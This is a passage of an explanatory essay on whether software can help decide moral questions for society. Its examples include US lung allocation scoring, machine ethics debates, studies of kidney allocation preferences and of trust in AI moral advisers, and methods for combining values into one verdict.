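# Can software help decide moral questions for society?

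## What moral decision software is and what its critics deny

Moral decision software helps people make choices that depend on moral considerations as well as facts. It may rank, score, or comment on the options. Researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether a machine can handle such considerations. Meanwhile, public bodies have used simple versions, for example in organ transplantation.

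When lungs from a donor become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could medically receive them. The patient at the top gets the first offer, and if the transplant team declines it on the patient's behalf, the offer passes to the next patient. The ranking comes from a score described in the *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, published by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. The score combines eight factors: the patient's expected survival without a transplant, expected survival with one, blood type, height, antibodies that rule out some donors, whether the patient joined the list before turning 18, whether the patient once donated an organ, and the distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's.

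Some of this is factual. A statistical model estimates how many of the next 365 days a patient can expect to live without new lungs, and later deaths and recoveries can show that the model was wrong. No such evidence could refute the rules that give almost 19 of the 100 available points for being a child and almost 5 for having been a living donor. These figures are weights, which set how much a change in one feature counts against a change in another. People choose them and change them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, raised distance's share of the score from 10 to 15 percent in November 2025 and cut every other share in proportion, according to its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). More and more lungs were going to patients outside the ranked order, and OPTN's board hoped that shorter journeys would reverse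 this. The change could affect who receives the next pair of lungs without affecting any patient's prognosis.

Even the factual part involves a choice. The scoring system the United States used until 2023 counted predicted survival over the first year after the transplant, and the current one counts it over the first five years. A statistician can measure how accurate each prediction is, but that doesn't settle which period ought to matter.

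People also disagree about which facts should count at all in deciding who gets a kidney. A fact that counts morally for or against an option in a particular case is called a morally relevant feature. The philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report early survey results on these features in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). Nearly all respondents thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and likelihood of success should count, and the great majority thought that race, religion and wealth should not. They were divided over whether to consider a patient's criminal record or the number of children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient.

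A moral question for society is a choice that someone imposes on many people who disagree about values. What one person eats for dinner may raise moral questions, but it doesn't qualify because the decision binds nobody else. A weight limit on a bridge binds every driver, but it doesn't qualify either, because drivers agree on its purpose and any dispute is about engineering. The lung list qualifies because patients cannot choose a different ranking and people disagree about how much being a child should count. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) gives public health and infrastructure planning as further cases in which fairness can conflict with overall welfare. This conflict does not depend on open disagreement, since an official deciding alone would still have to weigh one against the other. The definition leaves open whether such questions have correct answers.

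### Three roles for software

In its most modest role, the software only estimates the consequences of each option, as the lung survival model does. People must still judge whether those consequences are good or bad, and they have already made one judgement by choosing which consequences the software should estimate.

Software in an advising role also gives a verdict on what ought to be done, which a person or public body can accept or reject. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a program that would advise a transplant surgeon by predicting what she would judge if she were well informed and unbiased. A mismatch with her actual judgement would give her a reason to stop and reflect. "The doctor still has to decide," they write. Calculation and advice are both forms of decision support, meaning software that ranks, scores or comments on options while a person or public body makes the decision.

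A decision is automated when the software's verdict takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor suggested that software might decide how to distribute aid after a disaster. He had in mind Hurricane Katrina, where he thought the human relief effort had been dangerously incompetent. Moor also warned that people may have good reason to keep a decision for themselves even if a machine could make it well.

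A real system can fill more than one of these roles. OPTN rules require the organisations that recover lungs to offer them in the order of the list, so ordinarily nobody compares the patient in ninth place with the patient in first place before the offer goes out. Doctors can decline an offer for their own patient, and hospitals can ask a review board to make an exception to a patient's score. The ranking looks like decision support to the surgeon weighing an offer, but much more like an automated decision to the patient in ninth place.

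### Four ways of building it

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that follow or reason with moral considerations. Researchers usually divide these systems into "top-down" ones that start from a theory, "bottom-up" ones that learn, and hybrids. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, traces this classification to a 2005 proposal. Newer systems built with language models fit it poorly.

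In the top-down method, known as programmed principles, a programmer writes general principles into the software and adds the facts of a case, and the program derives a verdict from them. *ApplE* (2025) is a recent contribution of this kind. It provides a formal vocabulary for ethical theories and the circumstances of an event, which other systems could use.

A system can also learn from human judgements. Researchers collect thousands of people's verdicts on described cases and train a program to find patterns that predict the verdicts on new cases. Nobody has to choose a moral theory first, but the program may predict people's verdicts without revealing any reasons they would recognise as their own.

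In a hybrid method, people first say which features ought to count. The program then learns how much weight to give each feature from the choices people make when the features conflict, such as when one patient is younger and the other has waited longer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer this method for allocating kidneys because it needs less data than unguided learning and produces a model people can inspect.

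A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to moral questions. The user can describe a case in ordinary words without listing its features, so the model must pick out what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises existing tests for skipping that step, since they typically present dilemmas with the relevant features already highlighted.

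These methods differ in who makes the moral choices. With programmed principles, whoever writes the principles makes them. A learning system's answers depend on whose verdicts the researchers collect, and a hybrid's also depend on who lists the features. With a language model, it is harder to say who made the choices, because its answers depend on a vast body of text and on further training by the developer.

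### How much of a moral agent the software must be

Critics sometimes assume that software must be a moral agent to be of any use on a moral question. Moor distinguished four kinds of "ethical agent", so this requirement could mean several different things. One machine can also belong to more than one kind.

- Ethical impact agents have effects that matter morally, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner to keep appointments.
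- Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Cockpit alarms that warn pilots of the ground belong here, as do cash machines that pay out the right amount.
- Explicit ethical agents process moral information about a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

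A program that only calculates consequences need only be an implicit ethical agent. A program that advises on what ought to be done must be an explicit one, at least within the field where it gives advice, because it has to deal with the moral considerations themselves. The definition of decision support does not require a full ethical agent. Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents because he thought full ones might never exist.

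How demanding this standard is depends on how strictly one reads "explicit". Tolmeijer and colleagues require only that moral premises appear directly in a system's programming or reasoning. The lung score meets that requirement, since anyone can read the weights in its formula. It would not meet Moor's own description, which requires sensitive judgements across varied situations and which he thought only science fiction had met. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related doubt about machine ethics as a whole. It argues that weak versions apply the word "ethics" to things that would not normally qualify, while strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. Tolmeijer and colleagues also complain that Moor never defines an agent, so one can dispute whether an autopilot is one. The missing definition matters less for decision support than for robots, because advisory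 software has to produce a verdict but someone else can act on it.

### The two main objections

One objection concerns the features the software takes into account, and the other concerns whether it is conscious. The objections are independent, because a program might have a perfect list of features and still feel nothing, or be conscious and still overlook something important.

The completeness objection runs as follows.

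1. A sound moral verdict must take account of every morally relevant feature of the choice.
2. Software can take account only of features that someone has represented in it and given a value.
3. Some relevant features will always be left out.
4. Therefore the verdicts of software are not sound.

Critics conclude that nobody should rely on such software for moral choices. The software can fail to account for a relevant feature in two ways. The feature may never get onto the list, as when the designers of a kidney program do not think to ask about a patient's dependants, or it may be on the list but nobody can say what number it deserves. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, supports the first worry, finding that current approaches have no general method for identifying the relevant features of a new situation. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in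 *Machine Ethics*, raise the second. They imagine a child-care robot that must compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and then consider education and health as well. To reach one answer, its programmers would have to multiply each value by a coefficient. Génova and colleagues regard such coefficients as rather arbitrary and describe value rationality as "beyond numbers".

Premise 2 is somewhat harder to defend for language models, since nobody writes out the features they respond to. But premise 1 is the most disputable step. Hospital committees and surgeons leave things out too, so a standard that demands every feature may condemn their verdicts along with the software's. An omission may also leave the ranking unchanged, as when the missing fact would have favoured the patient already in first place. A defender of the premise can answer that some omissions do reverse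 the result, and that people who rely on the ranking cannot identify those omissions without knowing the missing fact.

The mental-property objection takes a different route.

1. Moral judgement requires certain mental properties, such as feeling, consciousness or understanding.
2. Software lacks these properties.
3. Therefore software cannot judge morally.
4. Therefore software should not help to decide moral questions.

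Critics differ over which property is essential. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that it is sentience, the capacity to feel, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. In her view, an algorithm's values are at most entries on a list with numbers attached, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Génova and colleagues emphasize intention. They argue that if the morality of an act depends mainly on what the agent intends, a programmer who wants a machine to act ethically must first explain how a machine could intend anything, and therefore how it could be a subject.

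Moor rejects premise 1 as a general claim. A chess program plays well without being conscious, and he thinks ethical decisions likewise depend on whether the machine receives the necessary information and processes it acceptably. He concedes that a machine without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, which would turn a missing mental property into a missing feature. To remedy this, he suggests a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them.

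The most disputable step, however, is the one from 3 to 4. It assumes that only something capable of moral judgement should help with a moral decision, a premise critics do not always state. A table of survival rates helps a transplant committee, though nobody thinks the table makes moral judgements. Véliz concludes that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, which bears on whether they may decide but leaves open whether they may inform someone who does. The premise looks weak for software that only calculates consequences. It is somewhat stronger when the software recommends one patient over another, because a recommendation is a claim about what someone ought to do, and a critic can reasonably ask whether anything that does not understand the claim is in a position to make it.

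## The argument that software can correct human moral judgement

Software may or may not be able to understand moral claims, but the people who do understand them often judge badly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to look at their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but their members rarely review everything, and they may listen to some colleagues more than others whose views are just as good.

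Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think software could help. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Ignorance, confusion, bias and inconsistency often distort people's moral judgements.
2. People themselves reject judgements distorted in these ways.
3. Software can detect or reduce the distortion.
4. Therefore software can bring decisions closer to what people would judge under better conditions.

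Step 2 is meant to answer the objection that the software would impose somebody else's standard. People routinely accuse their opponents of being ignorant or biased, even if they deny that there are moral facts. This suggests that they already hold the standard, though they may not apply it to themselves.

The conclusion is only about what people would judge. A well-informed and impartial person might still be wrong, so anyone who wants to act on the result also needs a reason to think judgements made under better conditions are more likely to be right.

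### The ideal observer

One reason to think software can correct human moral judgement comes from a theory the philosopher Roderick Firth published in the early 1950s. Firth held, roughly, that a moral claim is a claim about how an "ideal observer" would react, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu list the observer's six traits in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017). It knows every non-moral fact, can picture and use all of them at once, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person.

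Firth stipulated that the observer knows every fact, not just the relevant ones, because picking out the relevant ones would already assume an account of morality. Software cannot know every fact, so somebody has to tell it which facts matter.

Critics objected that no ideal observer exists. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid much of this difficulty by using a weaker version of the theory, in which an ideal observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong but need not be what makes it wrong. They also require less of the observer, who must only be informed, rational and impartial. An approximation can then be useful without being infallible, as a better-informed witness is. But getting closer to the ideal in one respect doesn't guarantee a better verdict. If two facts cancel each other out, a judge who learns only one of them may end up further from the right answer than a judge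 who knows neither.

### What informed people would think about the death penalty

Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a famous claim of this kind in 1972. He wrote that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed. Social scientists have turned his remarks into three hypotheses: the public is ignorant about the death penalty, an informed public would generally oppose it, and information has little effect on people who support it as retribution, or deserved punishment.

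Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that research has confirmed the Marshall hypothesis, but the evidence is more mixed. Vidmar and Sarat reported on interviews with 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976). Support for the death penalty fell after the interviewers gave people information, particularly about whether the penalty does any good, but perhaps not far enough to produce a majority against it. According to *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, people lacked knowledge beforehand, but an informed public opposed the penalty in only some tests. The more a person's support rested on retribution, the less the information changed it.

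The kind of information may matter too. In *Executing the Innocent*, participants learned about innocent people sentenced to death, and support for the death penalty fell across the whole range of opinion, even though many participants were probably retributivists. People who think murderers deserve to die have good reason to care whether the condemned are guilty, even if they have little reason to care whether executions deter crime.

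These studies partly support the argument, because they show that researchers can test what people would think if they knew more. They also show that it matters who chooses the facts. Some disagreement remains even when people have the same information, because they differ over what punishment is for. Software that only corrects for ignorance would not resolve that disagreement.

### A method for kidneys

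Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg extend Marshall's idea to transplants with the hybrid method introduced above. In full, it works like this.

1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and also which should not.
2. They edit the answers by clarifying vague ones and merging duplicates. They can also add features that philosophers have proposed and that respondents may simply not have thought of.
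3. They show the edited list to new respondents, who can add or remove features. After as many rounds as necessary, they have one list of features that people regard as relevant, one of features that people regard as irrelevant, and one of features in dispute.
4. They construct pairs of patients for whom the features conflict, so that one patient has more dependants, say, and the other drank less. Respondents choose who should get the kidney or ask for a coin flip.
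5. A program learns from these choices which features really influence each person and how the features interact. Researchers test it on choices it has not seen before.
6. They correct the resulting model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

Respondents have to choose between patients because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should have. The coin flip indicates which differences a person considers too small to matter. Step 5 has to allow for interactions between features, since having five children may count in a patient's favour unless the patient has been convicted of child abuse. The next section covers how a program turns weights into a verdict.

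The first five steps are a careful survey of opinion, and all the improvement comes from step 6. To correct for ignorance, researchers would give respondents different amounts of information and measure how their answers change. To correct for confusion, they would vary the number of features they show. If someone gives a feature great weight when the patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the extra detail may have confused that person, or it may have changed what the feature meant in that case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

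To reduce bias, researchers can hide race and wealth from respondents and from the program, but a postal code may reveal both. They would therefore compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney, and adjust the model if the rates differ. That comparison requires data on race, so researchers cannot leave race out of the system entirely.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and say they had not tested all of them. They argue that the surgeon at 3 a.m. can be more confident in his choice if a model trained on his earlier judgements agrees with it. But if the correction fails, the model may agree because it has learned his prejudices.

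### An adviser that starts from the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor" that would ask users for their principles more directly. Someone who cares about animals could tell the software so, and it would find a restaurant that meets her standard. Someone without clear principles would answer questions about what she considers appropriate in various situations, and the software would derive rules from her answers. Officials could also use it. In an epidemic, it would estimate how the disease was likely to spread and recommend the most effective measure that respected privacy and autonomy as far as possible.

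Like Firth's observer, the adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. But it would only tell users what they ought to do given their own principles, so a cruel user would get efficient advice on how to be cruel. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts set basic limits, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal. They accept that killing or stealing is occasionally justified and that nobody should rely on the adviser in those cases.

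They also think the advice could lead people to revise their principles. Suppose a user says she is a utilitarian, someone who thinks people ought to do whatever produces the most good overall. The adviser tells her to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she was never really a utilitarian. This seems a plausible benefit for an individual, but a public body would first have to decide which principles to enter, and the people it serves do not share one set.

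### How consistent people are

Inconsistency is the easiest of the four distortions to measure, since nobody has to decide which answer is right. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be hard. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, which used different patient features.

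For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often each person chose the patient they usually chose. This was at least 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs, and 86 to 88 percent on the hard pairs in the larger study. In one hard pair, the first patient stood to gain 10 years of life and the second 20, but the first had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependant. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, and some were no more consistent on the hard ones than a coin toss.

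People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't being careless. They wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by the participants' own weights. Some of this may be indifference rather than error, since a person who has no preference between two patients can pick either without contradicting herself. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would care which of them was chosen.

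The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Models of different people agreed almost as often, on about 73 percent. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the session models still agreed only 89 percent of the time.

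The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might be more consistent, though Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) note in *Computational ethics* that clinicians who ration intensive care often follow implicit principles, which can vary between clinicians and may be internally inconsistent.

People do waver, as the argument claims, but this is also a problem for the proposed remedy. Answers are least reliable on the hard pairs, which reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another. A program trained on a single session could reflect a person's mood that day rather than their values. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same questions on several occasions before basing any important policy on the answers.

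### Why success in prediction does not carry over

Once someone has set the weights, a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. This consistency has been useful in prediction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, often predict outcomes better than experts do, even when the weights are crude. Later reviews of many comparisons between formulas and experts found that formulas usually match or beat expert judgement.

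Researchers who compared formulas with experts could check the predictions of both against what happened. If a formula and an admissions officer disagree about which students will graduate, one can wait and see who graduates. No later outcome can settle which patient ought to have received a kidney, so these comparisons do not establish that a formula would be better than a surgeon at deciding who should get one.

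Researchers can check whether a model predicts a person's verdicts, and the non-linear models that Boerstler and colleagues trained did so with about 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy here means matching the person's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If a surgeon undervalues older patients, an accurate model of her will undervalue them too, and more reliably than she does. The findings about prediction do apply to the factual parts of a moral decision, such as how long each patient is likely to live, and are a good reason to use software for those parts.

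### Who says what counts as a bias

Calling an influence a bias is a moral claim, because it means that the influence should not have affected the judgement. The kidney surveys showed that race is an easy case and a criminal record is a harder one. Some people think that considering a criminal record is prejudice and others think that ignoring it is unfair, so a program that corrects for its influence is based on the first view.

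Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the software should exclude only what people themselves say should not count. This works well for influences that almost nobody would defend, such as the order in which a survey presents the patients, but it doesn't help with features on the disputed list.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) make a more basic objection in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, that people have no stable set of values beneath their biases. They argue that people's priorities change with experience and context, and that people need this flexibility to deal with new situations. For example, people attend closely to intention and harm when they blame someone, and more to motive when they praise. A program might treat this as an inconsistency, but Liu and colleagues think that blame and praise serve different purposes. They add that users are never free of bias, and so can never enter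 their true values.

The complaint is most damaging to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which relies on principles the user stated in advance. The kidney method can let a feature's weight vary with context, but someone must then separate sensible variation from confusion, and nobody has a dependable way to do that.

The objection doesn't rule out a more modest use of software. Awad and colleagues want researchers to go back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, revising either until they fit together, a process that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They imagine an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health, a principle that seems reasonable. Testing then shows that it puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, because poverty has left them with more illnesses, and people can decide whether to change the principle. The software only reveals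 the pattern, which doesn't require a theory of bias, whereas correcting it automatically would.

### Whether people would take the advice

Software that gives good moral advice won't correct people's judgement if they ignore it. Liu and colleagues expect some users to obey a moral adviser without thinking, and others to accept its advice when it agrees with them or disregard it and ask someone else, much as people do with other advisers. Those who obey without thinking may also get worse at making moral judgements because they stop making them, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider that fear overblown.

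*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of trust with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, about 1,000 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas in which killing or sacrificing one person would save several. They then read advice that the researchers attributed to either a human expert or an AI. People trusted identical advice less when it was attributed to the AI, and they were less willing to rely on the AI for other issues. They would also have blamed someone more for following the AI's advice. Even people who agreed with that advice expected to agree with the AI less often in future than with a human.

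Myers and Everett also found that people trusted utilitarian advisers less than advisers who refused to sacrifice anyone, even after allowing for whether participants agreed with the advice. This held for both human and AI advisers. In a later study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisers, and almost half picked the consistent utilitarian as the one most likely to be an AI. The adviser they trusted most refused to kill one person whether the number saved was 5 or about 1,000. They trusted it more than an adviser that changed its answer when the number rose. A developer seeking users' trust might therefore build a more rigid adviser than the moral question calls for.

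These results don't show that the distrust is deserved, and Myers and Everett treat whether people should trust such advisers as a separate question. A moral adviser also doesn't have to be utilitarian, and a model of the surgeon's own judgement would be utilitarian only if she were. Attitudes may also depend on the setting. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes research in which participants credited a chatbot with more moral agency in high-stakes cases when it sounded competent, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. However, people can see something as a moral agent without trusting it. For now, the surgeon who gets an unwelcome answer at 3 a.m. seems quite likely to overrule it, and a public body that follows such advice should expect more blame than if a person had given the same advice.

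### Reasons that do not depend on human error

There might be other reasons to use software even if it never improved on a careful human judge. Conitzer (2024) gives seven in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, but does not claim that they outweigh the drawbacks. One is that people judge badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved, which is close to the argument above. Most of the others would apply even if people judged well.

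Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. A self-driving car that meets a crash ahead must brake or swerve, and a passenger who has not been watching the road can't usefully take over. Other decisions are too numerous for people to make, such as whether to show a sensitive advertisement to each of millions of users. Software can also save money. A public health hotline might use it to decide which callers get one of its few human advisers, and spend the savings on prevention. Staff can limit the harm from advertising or hotline decisions by reviewing a sample afterwards, but nobody can review the car's decision in time. Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences of such rapid decisions could be.

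Software may also predict consequences better than people do, for instance when it proposes new drugs. But if it cannot explain its predictions, people will struggle to check its choices. Software can also make decisions more transparent. A hospital that commits to a fixed system can test it for bias in advance, and nobody can bribe the system. This benefit shrinks if staff can overrule the system whenever they like. Conitzer suggests letting them do so only when a supermajority of human judges agrees.

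His remaining reason, complex optimisation, makes it harder to keep software in a purely advisory role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The number of possible combinations of swaps grows exponentially with the number of people, so no committee could look through them all. A program could give the committee a shortlist, but it would first need a way to rank the combinations. If age or waiting time ought to count, the ranking has to include it before the committee sees any options.

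## How software combines several values into one verdict

A program that ranks kidney swaps has to combine considerations such as age and waiting time into a single ranking. This is an example of value aggregation, which means combining the morally relevant features of an option into one overall evaluation. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides this process into three stages.

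In moral evaluation, the software identifies the features that matter in the context, judges each option by them and gives it a status, perhaps a number, so that the options can be compared. In moral assessment, it uses those results to classify options as permissible, impermissible, obligatory and so on. In moral decision, it picks one of the permissible options, and can also consider cost or the user's tastes. If no option is permissible, the software needs a fallback, such as choosing the least objectionable option, asking a person or postponing the decision.

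The lung ranking is almost entirely evaluation, because the scores alone determine the order of offers. Other systems rely much more on assessment, and changing their assessment rule can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on the evaluation.

### Counting favourable features or applying a veto

Baum and Slavkovik's example is a social media moderation program that has to decide whether to keep or remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack. In one version of the case, the post is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. The hour of posting and the author's name are irrelevant. Baum and Slavkovik rate both options on three features.

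| Feature of the photograph | Removing the post | Leaving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | favourable | unfavourable |
| Is in the public domain | neutral | favourable |
| Is a historical document | unfavourable | favourable |

One way to combine these ratings is to count the favourable ones. Removing the post gets 1 and leaving it up gets 2. If the program permits only options with at least two favourable ratings, it must leave the post up.

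If any unfavourable feature instead vetoes an option, neither option is permissible, because each has one. The platform still has to act, and postponing the decision would leave the post up in the meantime. A program could also judge each option only by its most decisive feature. If the photograph's historical importance counts decisively against removing it, and the child's nakedness counts decisively against leaving it up, both options are unfavourable and the program has no reason to prefer either.

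The ratings in the table are the same under every rule, so people who agree on every row could still disagree about the post because they disagree about the rule. The table also omits that the child in the picture, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive, which Baum and Slavkovik mention earlier as morally salient. Treating this as a reason against leaving the post up would change the score under a rule that subtracts unfavourable features, but not under one that only counts favourable ones.

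### Minimum conditions for combining values

Baum and Slavkovik set four conditions that any function for combining moral values should meet.

- Idempotence: if there is only one value, the function returns it unchanged.
- Neutrality: adding a morally neutral value makes no difference.
- Positive responsiveness: adding a morally positive value raises the result.
- Pareto: raising one value while the others stay the same never lowers the result.

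Simple addition meets all four conditions if zero stands for neutral. Averaging fails because an option with one good feature worth 80 would drop to 60 if it gained another worth 40. Taking the highest value also fails, because a smaller second benefit would add nothing.

The conditions cannot all hold if the scale has a maximum. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, a range Baum and Slavkovik give as an example. An option with a single feature worth 1 must get a result of 1, so adding another good feature cannot raise the result. An easy fix is to let totals exceed the maximum for a single feature.

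The conditions are weak enough that most people could accept them, but they don't determine how much each feature should count. They also depend on two assumptions. The first is that the values should be combined at all, which some philosophers dispute. The second is that values as different as dignity and historical truth can be measured on the same scale, which is the subject of a later section.

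### The weighted sum

The US lung score is a weighted sum. The software rates a patient on each feature from 0 to 100, multiplies each rating by that feature's weight, and adds up the results. If the weights w add up to 1 and the ratings are r, the formula is:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose patient A is rated 80 for urgency and 40 for expected survival after a lung transplant, and patient B is rated 50 and 75. A is in more immediate danger, but B would probably live longer after the transplant. A also has a biological disadvantage that makes suitable donors hard to find, so A is rated 100 on that factor and B, who has no such disadvantage, is rated 0.

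| Weights | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency counts twice as much as survival | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Urgency and survival count equally | 60 | 62.5 |
| Urgency 45%, survival 45%, biological disadvantage 10% | 64 | 56.25 |

Both patients' health is the same in every row, but the ranking changes. A leads when urgency has twice the weight, and B leads when the two weights are equal. The patients tie when urgency has about 54 percent of the weight, so a committee undecided between 50 and 60 percent is in effect choosing between B and A. Adding the third feature puts A back in front, even with a weight of only 2.5 percent.

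A weighted sum requires that the amount of one feature needed to make up for a loss in another not depend on the level of any third feature. Decision theorists call this preferential independence. The formula guarantees it. If two patients have the same blood type, they get the same number of points for it, so their order cannot depend on which type they share.

That seems acceptable for blood type but wrong for number of children in the earlier kidney example, where children counted in a patient's favour unless the patient had been convicted of child abuse. If both patients have such a conviction, the number of children should presumably stop mattering, but a plain weighted sum would still award points for each child. A designer can add a separate term for the combination of children and conviction. However, a score with nine features has 36 possible pairs, and someone would have to decide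 which pairs need a term and how large each term should be.

Features can be independent in this sense even if they tend to occur together, as youth and long survival do, although the score may then count the same consideration twice, which is a separate problem. Features can also be independent when their scales are curved. On the US lung scale, losing a day of expected life earns more points for a patient with four days left than for one with a hundred. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the proposal that went to OPTN's board, that the day is a quarter of the time the first patient has to find a donor, but only a hundredth of the second patient's.

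### Thresholds and strict priority

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one feature can outweigh a loss in any other, unless the weights are too small. Thresholds and priority rules can prevent such trade-offs.

A threshold excludes options that fall below a minimum. If the lung programme required a rating of at least 45 for expected survival, patient A, rated 40, would be excluded however urgent the case. So would a patient rated 44.9, although no doctor could tell that patient apart from an eligible one rated 45.

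A strict priority rule ranks features and considers a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. If urgency comes first, patient A beats patient B whether their urgency scores are 80 to 50 or 50.1 to 50, even if B could expect to live years longer after the transplant. Strict priority may suit something like a right, which people often think no amount of convenience should override. It is harder to defend for features that vary by small degrees.

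The old US lung allocation rules show what can go wrong. They sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, age group and blood type, and every patient in a higher class came before every patient in a lower one. The lung allocation score, which reflected medical need, ranked patients only within a class. For adult donors, the nearest zone extended 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital. Stewart, Wood and colleagues point out in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021) that distance therefore had no importance within a zone and infinite importance between zones.

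Two adults have the same blood type as a lung donor. One is 200 nautical miles away with a lung allocation score of 50, and the other is 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90. The old rules offered the lungs to the nearer patient first because the sicker one was a mile beyond the distance cutoff. Stewart and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to the old rankings, and it puts the sicker patient first, with 2.851 to the nearer patient's 1.608.

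The current lung policy combines these methods. Under one of its thresholds, the organisations that recover organs must offer an available kidney or liver along with the lungs if the patient's lung score is at least 28. A weighted sum can also produce strict priority without an explicit rule. When the new score began, being under 18 was worth 20 points and being close to the donor at most 10, so a difference in distance alone could not put an adult ahead of a child.

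### How the United States asked people for weights

The older lung allocation score was a weighted sum of two estimates: how many days a patient could expect to live over the next year without a transplant, and how many over the first year with one. The first counted twice as much as the second, so one day less without a transplant raised the score as much as two more days with one. With equal weights, the score would have measured how much life a transplant was likely to add. The double weight gave more priority to patients who were likely to die soon without one.

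OPTN wanted to replace the classes with one score that included everything, and in 2020 it invited people to help choose the weights. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports responses from 196 people. Staff at transplant hospitals made up 44 percent of them and patients 31 percent. The patient category consisted mostly of transplant recipients and their relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise.

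Participants compared six features in pairs: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biological disadvantages, being under 18, having been a living donor, and the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient, which depends on distance. For each of the 15 pairs, they chose which feature should count for more and rated the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme).

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1980s or slightly earlier, treats such answers as ratios and turns them into weights. Someone might rate urgency as twice as important as survival, survival as three times as important as distance, and urgency as six times as important as distance. Weights of 60 percent for urgency, 30 percent for survival and 10 percent for distance fit all three answers exactly. If the person had instead rated urgency as only three times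 as important as distance, no weights would fit all three answers, and the method would calculate a compromise that might not match any of them.

On average, the six groups of participants ranked being a child first and efficiency last, but they disagreed about much of the rest. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past living donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. When participants weighed only urgency against survival, the general public gave urgency 36 percent of the weight and hospital staff gave it 56 percent. The old score gave urgency 67 percent, more than any group did.

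The table shows how the weights changed. The figures for the old rules are estimates for adult donors. The figures for the exercise weight each group of participants equally and add up to 98, presumably because of rounding. The last column reflects the proportional cut that OPTN made when it raised the share for distance.

| Feature | Old rules | 2020 exercise | Policy at launch | Since November 2025 |
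|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
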